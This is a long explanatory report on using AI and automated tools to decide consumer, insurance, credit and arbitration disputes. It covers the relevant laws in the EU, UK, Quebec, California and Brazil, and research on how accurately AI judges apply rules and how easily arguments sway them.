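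This took far more work than checking a code, but most of the links would also exist if Suluki was telling the truth, because her mother knew her details, lived at the address and shared the bank account that paid the bills. Matching details help rule out a stranger but do little to rule out a relative, which was also the bank's difficulty with the shoes on the family tablet. Having a second person repeat the same checks does not solve this problem.

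The appeal court still ruled for the bank. Chin wrote that the law requires reasonable investigations, not perfect ones. He held that even if the mother did open the account without permission, no reasonable investigation would have led the bank to a different answer. A lender can therefore get a dispute wrong without breaking the law. The CFPB (2023) had argued in the case that a lender must delete any information it cannot verify, which would decide doubtful cases in the consumer's favor.

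Volume also limits what investigators can do. ProPublica reported that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million entries in 2021. If each worked 2,000 hours that year and they looked at every entry, they would have had about 32 seconds for each one. TransUnion has since hired more people but won't say how many.

### Refused health-insurance claims

Health insurers refuse to cover some treatments in advance and others after the patient has received them. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which handled bills for care that patients had already received. Software compared each test or procedure with a list of those Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not on the list, the software queued the claim for refusal, and a Cigna doctor signed off on the refusals in batches.

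According to journalists who saw internal company records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims using PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, while five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna called the reporting misleading and said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment and did not stop anybody from getting care. No court has tested the figures at trial. Patients have sued over PxDx, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue.

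The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns its nH Predict tool, which compares a patient with records of earlier patients to predict how many days of care she will need after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the predicted days ran out, even when the patient's own doctors disagreed, and pressed employees to stay close to the prediction. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff plan care and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

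In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let their claim for breach of contract proceed. UnitedHealth's own plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, so the court could consider whether they did. The judge did not decide whether software had made the decisions instead.

Several states now require a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. In California, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional has been allowed to make that decision since January 2025. Arizona's law, which took effect in the summer of 2026, also requires the insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement. These added requirements matter because a doctor had already signed every PxDx refusal at Cigna. Neither law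 sets a minimum time per case. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, the privately run Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case, or to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

### Who gains from a wrong refusal?

An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless the patient appeals. It may lose customers later, but many patients get their insurance through an employer and can't easily leave. When a card dispute is wrongly rejected, the shop keeps the payment, but the customer's bank makes the first decision and has some reason to keep her happy. A credit bureau that leaves a wrong entry in place saves the cost of an investigation, though it doesn't receive the debt payment. Its paying clients are lenders and other businesses, and the people in its files cannot opt out.

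Outside pressure seems to strongly affect how credit bureaus resolve complaints. According to ProPublica, Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints made through the CFPB in the consumer's favour in 2024, but less than 1% in 2025, after the new administration had sharply cut back the regulator's work. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, which had just agreed to its consent order, showed no similar fall. Rates had also dropped earlier. The CFPB found that the three bureaus together reported relief on nearly 25% of the complaints it studied from 2019, but on less than 2% in 2021.

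The bureaus blame a surge in baseless complaints from firms that charge people to challenge bad entries. This explanation has some support, because monthly credit-reporting complaints rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* (2026). But even if every extra complaint had been baseless, that growth would cut a 20% rate only to about 3%. It also doesn't explain why Equifax did so much better than Experian.

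A financial ombudsman has less to gain from a refusal. In the UK, a customer whose bank rejects her complaint can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. An investigator gives a first view, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. That decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the decision to be based on what is fair and reasonable "in the opinion of the ombudsman". Software could sort or summarise the files, but an ombudsman who signed an AI's draft without forming an opinion would not meet this requirement.

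### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

Few people challenge a health insurer's refusal, and those who do often win. KFF, a US health-policy research group, publishes figures from insurers' reports to the government. The table shows these figures alongside the families' allegation about nH Predict.

| Refusals | Share that people appeal | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|
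| Medicare Advantage, requests for approval in advance, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7%, at least in part |
| Plans sold on HealthCare.gov, claims, 2023 | Under 1% | 44% |
| nH Predict, as the families allege | About 0.2% | Over 90% |

Card payments have no matching figure, because Visa's 106 million are customers' disputes rather than their appeals against refusals. The bureaus also do not publish how many people succeed through their internal systems.

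The families' figures, even if correct, do not show that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, as they claim. At an appeal rate of 0.2%, patients challenge two of every 1,000 refusals. Winning nearly all of those appeals is almost no evidence of how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong because, as with the British benefit appeals, the people who appeal are not a random sample. Some appeal because they have a determined doctor or a relative who can write the appeal letter.

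Of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals, patients appealed 117 and won about 96. The share of refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.6%, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

Let e be the share of refusals that are wrong, w the share of wrong refusals that patients appeal, and r the share of right refusals that they appeal. If appeals always reach the right answer, the success rate is e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·r). Suppose 200 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong, and patients appeal 48% of those and about 2.6% of the 800 right ones. They file 117 appeals and win 96. Now suppose 800 are wrong, and patients appeal 12% of those and 10.5% of the 200 right ones. They again file 117 appeals and win 96, even though the error rate is four times as high.

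The success rate also depends on new evidence, as in the benefit tribunals, and on how readily the company concedes. Experian's relief rate fell by a factor of about twenty in a year, and more accurate records alone are very unlikely to explain a drop that large.

As with routing, a random sample gives a better estimate of the error rate if it includes refusals that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department took such a sample of 250 refusals of advance approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Its 2022 report estimated that 13% of such refusals were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. That still affects many patients, but it is far below the 82% that the appeals alone might suggest.

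## What does the law allow AI to decide?

A doctor signed every PxDx refusal at Cigna, and a human arbitrator signs every award that the AAA's AI drafts. Whether a signature is enough depends on which law applies. Some rules require only that a person be able to change the outcome. Others require a person to really take part in the decision, and a few forbid an adjudicator to delegate any part of it.

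### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties according to what software is for. It bans a few uses and lists many more in Annex III as "high-risk", meaning they are legal but come with extra duties. Point 8 of the list includes AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to specific facts. It also includes AI that does similar work in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

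Under Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, AI used in alternative dispute resolution is high-risk only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, and AI used for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, is not high-risk. Under the same recital, final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide how judges read a law but create no duties of their own, and none of the Act's binding articles forbids an AI judge. A country that wanted one would have to meet the high-risk rules and also satisfy its own constitution and the right to a fair trial, which would probably be harder.

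If the bathroom dispute went to a French court, software that worked out how much the customer owed would be high-risk. So would an AI arbitrator like the AAA's, because an award binds both sides. A bank's software for disputed card payments probably would not be, since the bank is handling its own customer's complaint. Annex III lists software that scores people's creditworthiness, sets the price of their health insurance or decides whether they get essential public benefits, but not software that refuses a private insurance claim. Many mass financial disputes therefore seem to fall outside the high-risk class.

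Article 6(3) exempts software on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The software must fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It does a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a judgment.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
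- It prepares for an assessment on the list, for example by translating documents.

Software that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, stays high-risk even if it fits one of these descriptions.

The last description is the hardest to apply. Putting the builder's forty text messages in date order is clearly preparation. Summarising each side's case can affect the outcome, even though it also sounds like preparation, because the builder may lose if the summary leaves out the pipe that somebody else fitted. A tool like Stanford's Default Assistant goes further by marking legal requirements "Satisfied", which applies the law to the facts. The software's provider makes the first judgement about whether the exemption applies and has to document that judgement. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on this classification, according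 to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk software so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the software. The oversight measures must match the risks, the software's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, the court or arbitral body that uses the software must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

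Article 14's requirements concern what a reviewer is able to do. A court could buy well-designed software, train its judges to use it, and still have some of them sign drafts without reading them. The article sets no minimum time per case and does not require anyone to count how many wrong drafts the judges catch.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, postponed them. For the uses in Annex III, including the administration of justice, they now start on December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The omnibus also clarified the grace period for older systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the 2024 text, a system already on the market when the duties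 start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A court that buys its software early may therefore have several years before the rules apply.

### When is a score already a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies whatever type of software is used.

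Software may still decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Germany's automated payment orders probably fall under the second exception, because German procedural law expressly allows machine processing. Article 22 does not protect companies, so the builder could invoke it as a sole trader but a large construction firm could not.

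The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that without this reading, borrowers would have nobody to turn to, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not officially have decided anything.

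The same reasoning could apply to an AI recommendation in a dispute, though it is difficult to say how much reliance is too much. The rate at which people follow an AI shows little about how carefully they review its recommendations unless the AI's error rate is also known. Suppose an ombudsman's staff follow the AI's recommendation in 990 of 1,000 complaints. If the AI was right in exactly those 990, careful staff who worked out every answer themselves would have ended up with the same figure.

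A later ruling, in February 2025, dealt with the right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a usable account of how the assessment had treated their personal data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, a regulator or court has to see the information and weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The case also suggests that an effect can be "significant" when very little money is involved.

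The 2026 omnibus did not change Article 22. Its title, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), indicates that it amended the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

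The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under these rules, in force since February 2026, software alone can make significant decisions about people in most cases. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her give her views, get a human to intervene and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British health insurer therefore has less freedom to automate refusals than a bank has to automate card disputes, even if the sums are the same.

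These rules apply when a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". Guidance issued before the Act by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, sets a fairly demanding standard for meaningful involvement. Reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and they must have the authority and competence to go against it. They must also weigh and interpret the recommendation, considering all the input data and any other relevant factors.

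By these criteria, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a refusal is not meaningfully involved. A clerk who opens the source page for each quote before accepting an AI's answer probably is. An arbitrator who reads the AI's summaries closely but skims the exhibits is harder to classify, and the criteria give no cut-off. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, which might settle some of these cases.

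An organisation that fails the test may still be acting lawfully if it accepts that its decisions are automated and offers the safeguards. It is then in much the same position as a forum where AI decides and a party may object.

### An arbitrator and five missing sources

Data-protection law regulates how organisations make decisions about people, but it rarely determines whether an arbitrator's award stands. *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary, describes an April 2026 case in Montreal as apparently the first in which a court set aside an award drafted by AI.

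The Quebec Superior Court case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) began as a payment dispute. In August 2019, Osman, a care provider, signed agreements with the public health service to house adults needing care. The first resident arrived in July 2022, and Osman received nothing for the time before that, although it had places available. Osman and ARIHQ, which represents such providers, claimed about C$1.2 million.

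Their contract required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The health service gave its final refusal on November 3, 2021, and ARIHQ sent its notice on August 1, 2024. The claimants argued that the 90-day limit was invalid, because Quebec law does not let a contract change the legal time limit for suing, which is three years for a breach of contract. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard both sides for half a day in July 2025. A month later he dismissed the claim as too late.

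His award supported the 90-day limit with a scholarly article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitral award. None of the five seems to exist. The citation numbers of the three judgments belong to real cases on other subjects. The nearest match for the earlier award is a labour tribunal's decision about a 30-day limit set by statute, but the arbitrator cited the earlier award as an example of a limit in a contract. According to the Quebec Superior Court, he relied on no other case law or scholarship in his own reasoning. The health service objected that nobody had brought expert evidence of AI use. Judge Martin Sheehan answered that a civil court requires proof only on the balance of probabilities.

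The claimants' argument about the time limit failed. A Quebec court cannot set aside an award because the arbitrator got the law wrong, even badly wrong. Sheehan also pointed out that the province's Court of Appeal had upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract, so the arbitrator's result was at least legally possible. He still set the award aside, because the arbitrator had not followed the procedure the parties had agreed to.

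### Why may an arbitrator not delegate?

Quebec's rules on setting aside awards do not mention AI, so Sheehan had to explain why letting AI write the reasons breaches the agreed procedure. His first reason was that the parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten names and could expect him to decide. He added that arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret so that the award reflects only their own opinion, and that people will stop trusting arbitration if they think a machine is making the decisions.

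His other argument, which matters most for drafts for signature, is that writing reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. The Quebec Superior Court took this point from an earlier Court of Appeal judgment. An arbitrator who starts from finished reasons skips the work of justifying the decision. Even if he reads them carefully and agrees with every sentence, he has not tested whether he could have written them himself.

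Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and translators, and may consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting. He also accepted that lawyers can use reliable AI tools if they check the results. The health service had cited rulings that accepted immigration officers' use of Chinook, a spreadsheet tool for displaying applications. Sheehan considered those cases different because the officers had made the decisions themselves and, according to the immigration department, Chinook contains no AI.

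The weakest step in the judgment is the inference from false citations that Jeanniot delegated the decision to AI. He might have decided for himself that the claim was late and then asked an LLM for cases to support his view. The evidence strongly suggests that nobody checked the citations, but it is less clear that no person decided the case. Sheehan treated the failure to check as an abdication of the arbitrator's role. That standard is defensible, but meeting it does not prove that AI chose the outcome.

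He then had to consider whether the breach had affected the award, and concluded that it probably had, because a party could reasonably believe that proper research would have made the arbitrator reconsider. Courts in other countries may require stronger proof. Quebec's provision closely follows the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, and Wolters Kluwer notes that some courts applying the treaty require proof that the outcome would have been different. Osman might have failed that test, since a real Court of Appeal decision supported the same result as the invented ones.

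Sheehan left open the possibility that an award could survive if the arbitrator made only minimal use of AI or used it on a less important issue. On an ordinary appeal, where judges look for legal errors, a correct decision might stand despite the breach. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, a law firm's note, still describes the case as widening the grounds for setting aside awards in Quebec. The winners gained only a new arbitration of a dispute that began in 2021, with 60 days to choose the new arbitrator.

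An AI-written award with accurate citations would be much harder to challenge, because the parties might never suspect that AI wrote it. The case also did not involve consent. People who opt in to the AAA's AI arbitrator know that AI will write the draft, so they could hardly complain that they expected otherwise. But Sheehan's point about writing reasons would apply equally to them.

### A challenge that was too small for federal court

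Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* calls an American case the first to seek a ruling on whether AI-assisted drafting amounts to outsourcing the arbitrator's role. John LaPaglia, who bought computer games on Valve's Steam platform, claimed that Valve's conduct had raised prices and cost him $3,266.72. An American Arbitration Association arbitrator heard his claim with those of 22 other people and rejected it in January 2025, after a two-week hearing. LaPaglia asked a federal court to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had combined the claims without his consent, refused to hear relevant evidence and outsourced his role to AI.

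His evidence of AI use was weaker than Osman's. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, he argued that the award contained false claims that nobody had made at the hearing, such as a remark about the gaming platform Roblox. He also reported that ChatGPT had classified the award as probably AI-generated. An invented fact justifies a closer look, though human adjudicators make such mistakes too. ChatGPT's classification adds almost nothing, because LLMs cannot reliably recognise AI-written text.

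The judge did not rule on any of this. In December 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* because it had no jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself let federal courts hear such challenges, so LaPaglia needed either an issue of federal law in the petition itself or a dispute worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. Even tripled, his damages came to $9,800.16. He would have needed about $65,200 more in lawyers' fees to reach the threshold, and his petition did not estimate those fees.

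State courts can hear smaller challenges, and Valve reported that a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award. But the disputes most likely to go to an AI arbitrator mostly fall below the federal threshold. The builder's $6,000 claim, for example, would be far below it. Clear federal rulings on delegation may therefore take a long time to appear.

### California's ban on delegation

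California has addressed this question in a statute, Senate Bill 574, which became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), a page that tracks the bill. It should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California statutes passed the year before. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for legislators, refers to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges relied carelessly on AI output.

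The new law bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. It also bars them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record unless they first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment.

The ban has no exception for small claims or for parties who agree to use AI. It covers only software that generates content such as text or images, so a statistical risk score is probably outside it. The law does not define "delegate", so its effect on the AAA's AI arbitrator is uncertain. The AAA could argue that the human arbitrator delegates nothing, because they review everything and may rewrite it before signing. A losing party could reply that the AI makes a preliminary decision, and that identifying and analysing the issues are parts of the decision-making process. That reply is a decent argument, at least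 on the wording.

An earlier version of the bill would have made judges disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI in preparing a ruling. Legislators removed this duty and instead told the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing AI standard. They also dropped a sentence that made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award regardless of AI use. The omission may make little practical difference, since the law preserves arbitrators' existing duty of reasonable competence and diligence.

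### How Brazil's courts sort AI uses by risk

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, took a graded approach to AI in Resolution 615 of March 2025. The resolution prohibits AI whose results people cannot review or change, and AI that ranks people by their behaviour or personal attributes to judge how plausible their claims are.

High-risk uses include weighing evidence in ways that could directly influence a decision, and reaching conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, including how much a claimant should receive. Courts must audit and monitor systems used for these tasks. Low-risk uses include transcribing hearings and producing text that helps a judge write a ruling, if the judge supervises the work, gives the instructions and decides on the final version.

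Two drafts of the same judgment can therefore belong in different risk classes. An LLM does high-risk work if it reads the bathroom file and concludes that the customer owes $3,500, but low-risk work if the judge has already decided on $3,500 and tells it to write up her reasons. This distinction makes sense and is close to Sheehan's concern about who does the reasoning. It is hard to enforce, though, because the finished document looks the same either way. Brazilian judges' heavy caseloads also give them a strong incentive to keep their instructions brief.

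### Which rules depend on the stakes?

These laws differ in whether they grade their requirements or draw a single line:

| Rule | What triggers it | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The software's purpose | Duties vary by type of use, and oversight must match the risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Little, once the effect is significant |
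| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Limits are tighter for sensitive data |
| The Quebec ruling | An arbitrator delegates the decision | Delegation is always a breach, but setting aside the award depends on how serious it was |
| California's SB 574 | An arbitrator delegates any part of the decision to generative AI | Nothing |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | A court's use of AI | Duties vary by task |

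None of the rules in the table becomes stricter as the sum in dispute rises. The EU and Brazil mostly use the type of task as a stand-in for the stakes. This separates transcription from judgment well, but it puts a tool that applies the law to a $200 fee in the same class as one that decides who keeps a house. Canada's federal government comes closer to grading by stakes, with a scale of impact levels for automated decisions.

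The rules also do little to address errors repeated across many cases. The European Commission can consider how many people a harm might affect when it adds a use to Annex III. Once the use is listed, a forum that decides ten thousand building disputes with one program has essentially the same duties as one that decides ten. Article 22 and the delegation rules concern one person or one award at a time, so they are poorly suited to a fault that costs many customers a few hundred dollars each.

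A single rule for disputes of every size has practical advantages. An arbitrator in California can know what the law forbids without estimating the harm from a mistake, and a company cannot avoid the rule by calling a dispute minor. The amount in dispute can also be a poor guide to harm, because losing $6,000 might bankrupt one builder and barely trouble another. The disadvantage is that the ban also covers a $500 claim by someone who cannot afford a human arbitrator and would prefer an AI's decision to none.

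Accuracy plays a small part in most of these tests. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure for software that decides disputes. In California, an arbitrator who delegates to an AI breaks the law however accurate the AI is.

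## How reliable is AI as the only decider?

A forum that may lawfully let AI decide alone still has to find out how often the AI would be wrong. Some steps are easy to check, such as whether a program calculated the interest on $6,000 correctly or flagged a claim that arrived a day late. It is much harder to check whether a program correctly found that a builder had "substantially finished" a bathroom, because two careful judges can read the same file and disagree, leaving no agreed answer to compare with the program's.

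### What can a study measure without an answer key?

Researchers use four main substitutes for the right answer, and a bad system can do well on any of them:

| What researchers measure | How a bad system can score well |
|---|---|
| Agreement with human judges | It repeats their mistakes |
| Consistency when the same case comes up again | It gives the same wrong answer every time |
| Resistance to irrelevant facts, such as a party's name | It ignores relevant facts as well |
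| Later events, such as a successful appeal | Few people appeal against its mistakes |

The Stanford project on default judgments shows that a program's agreement with a court can be a misleading measure of its accuracy. In one of the project's samples, the court approved all 100 requests but missed serious defects in six. A program that rejected only those six would have agreed with the court 94 times, and so would have scored lower on agreement than a program that approved everything.

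A good test changes some facts that should affect the ruling and some that should not. A program that always rules for the builder is perfectly consistent, and changing the customer's name will not affect its ruling, but it will also rule for the builder if he never turned up to do the work.

### Does AI apply legal rules correctly?

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, ran a test like this on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. They gave it a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the earlier experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

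Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that they had an LLM write and then edited lightly.

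Their later study, *Silicon Formalism*, asked newer models which state's law applies to a car accident, a more ordinary question that other researchers had put to 61 federal judges. A French news article, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, explains the design. Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the researchers took to mean the state where both parties lived. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic.

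Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech trade-press report, gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

| Decider | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 92% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 75% |
| US federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 50% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 50% on this task, and GPT-5, released four months later, scored 100%. A forum that relies on a study of last year's models could easily underestimate today's.

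South Dakota's standard leaves a judge some discretion, so a ruling that the researchers counted as a departure from the law might be defensible, and the 52% does not mean that federal judges get half their cases wrong. Posner and Saran warn that apparent inconsistency may come from judges deliberately trying to avoid an unjust result. But sympathy does not seem to explain the gap, because the judges in this experiment did not favour the more sympathetic party either. In a 2026 lecture, Posner said that judges had also made some factual and legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

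Posner and Saran regard the judges' flexibility as a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. In a passage quoted by US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, they treat the fact that GPT decided like students as one clue that it was the worse judge, since students are presumably worse judges than professionals. This argument is fairly weak, because professionals may be better overall and still be wrong to let a defendant's likeability affect a point of law. GPT-4o passed the usual test of resistance to irrelevant facts, which the judges failed.

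The better behaviour depends on the dispute. If the builder's contract required him to invoice within 30 days and he did so on day 31 because he was in hospital, many people would want a judge who looks for a lawful way to get him paid. In a card dispute, the shop and the customer mostly want the network to apply its rules the same way every time.

### Can AI write a judgment?

Poland's exam for new members of its National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, requires much more than the one-word answer needed to choose between two states' laws. Candidates need at least five years' experience in public procurement and civil law. They answer 50 multiple-choice questions, have two hours to write a judgment on a case study, and then sit an interview.

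*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the multiple-choice and written parts of the exam: GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and Bielik-11B-v2.6, a much smaller model trained mainly on Polish text. The researchers also built a search system to find relevant laws and rulings for the models. All three did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgment. Their weaknesses included invented material, wrong citations of legal provisions and poor reasoning.

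The team had prepared with five past exams, and the results looked satisfactory. They had also used LLMs to grade the written answers, but these grades often differed from the official examiners'. Using one LLM to grade another is cheap and popular, but a forum that tested its AI adjudicator this way might approve a system that human examiners would fail.

The models in the exam are now old. GPT-4.1, which failed it, also followed the law only half the time in the car-accident experiment, where GPT-5 made no mistakes. Current models would probably do better on the Polish exam too, though applying one rule correctly is much easier than writing a whole judgment. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) markets GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, to law firms and legal technology companies. But a model can be good at helping one side's lawyers without being good at deciding between two sides.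 The October 2026 test of legal work that Zhang and colleagues cite also suggests that models still need to improve. Having the official committee grade current models on the Polish exam would be a fairly cheap way to find out how well they do.

### Does the better advocate win?

A good adjudicator changes her mind when she hears a good argument, but does not side with a party just because it writes better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how AI judges respond to legal arguments. They used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about the answer.

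The experiment worked like this:

1. An LLM summarised the facts and the main legal question in each case.
2. Four AI advocates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side.
3. The researchers drew a case at random, with one argument for each side from two different advocates.
4. An AI judge read the facts and both arguments and named the winner.

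They repeated this about 24,000 times with 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of time to reason. Each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the arguments. For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the number of trials each advocate won out of n. This equals how far the more successful advocate's win rate is above 50%. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25.

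All 20 judges were persuadable. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The average was about 60–63% with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge. The table shows how often the stronger advocate won in each judge's most uneven pairing, and the results of two follow-up tests. The ranges cover different settings of the same model.

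| AI judge | Stronger advocate wins, most uneven pair | Winner changes when the two sides swap order | Judge changes its answer after hearing only the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the follow-up tests) | 66–73% | 11% | 7–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68–73% | 14–17% | 17–19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–79% | 16–18% | 11–18% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 83–91% | 16–24% | 74–76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63–67% | 58% | 82% |

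A low persuadability score can mislead, because a judge that decided by coin toss would score zero. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, appears the most independent by this measure when given both sides' arguments. But it nearly always sided with the argument when given only one, and swapping the order of the two arguments changed most of its decisions. It probably could not tell which argument was better.

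These results matter most when one side can afford a better advocate. Imagine 1,000 close disputes between a company and its customers, in which the company would win 500 if the advocates were equally good. If the company always had the stronger advocate and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, it would win about 600 to 630 based on the average figures, and about 790 in the most uneven pairing. The effect on a forum's whole caseload would be smaller, because most disputes are easier than these appeals. If one dispute in ten were this close, the company would win about 10 to 29 more disputes per thousand.

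In the experiment, however, the strongest and weakest advocates were a newer and an older OpenAI model, and many customers could afford the newer one. AI might therefore narrow the gap between a bank's lawyers and a customer who would otherwise write her own letter, unless the bank has access to something much better.

It is also partly right for the better advocate to win. Suttle and Lillis gave advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments and had them compete against the same model without the summary. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin, so legal content made some difference. But two law graduates who compared pairs of the advocates' arguments ranked the advocates differently from the AI judges. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest, though both agreed with the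 AI judges in rating GPT-5.1 highest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their rankings are not a reliable standard either.

The study cannot show whether AI would favour richer parties more than human judges already do, because no human judges decided the same cases with the same arguments. Good lawyers persuade people too, perhaps more often than they persuade AI. The study also gives no error rate, because the researchers chose cases with no agreed answer. The AI judges read short arguments about settled facts, whereas a builder and his customer would argue about what caused the leak.

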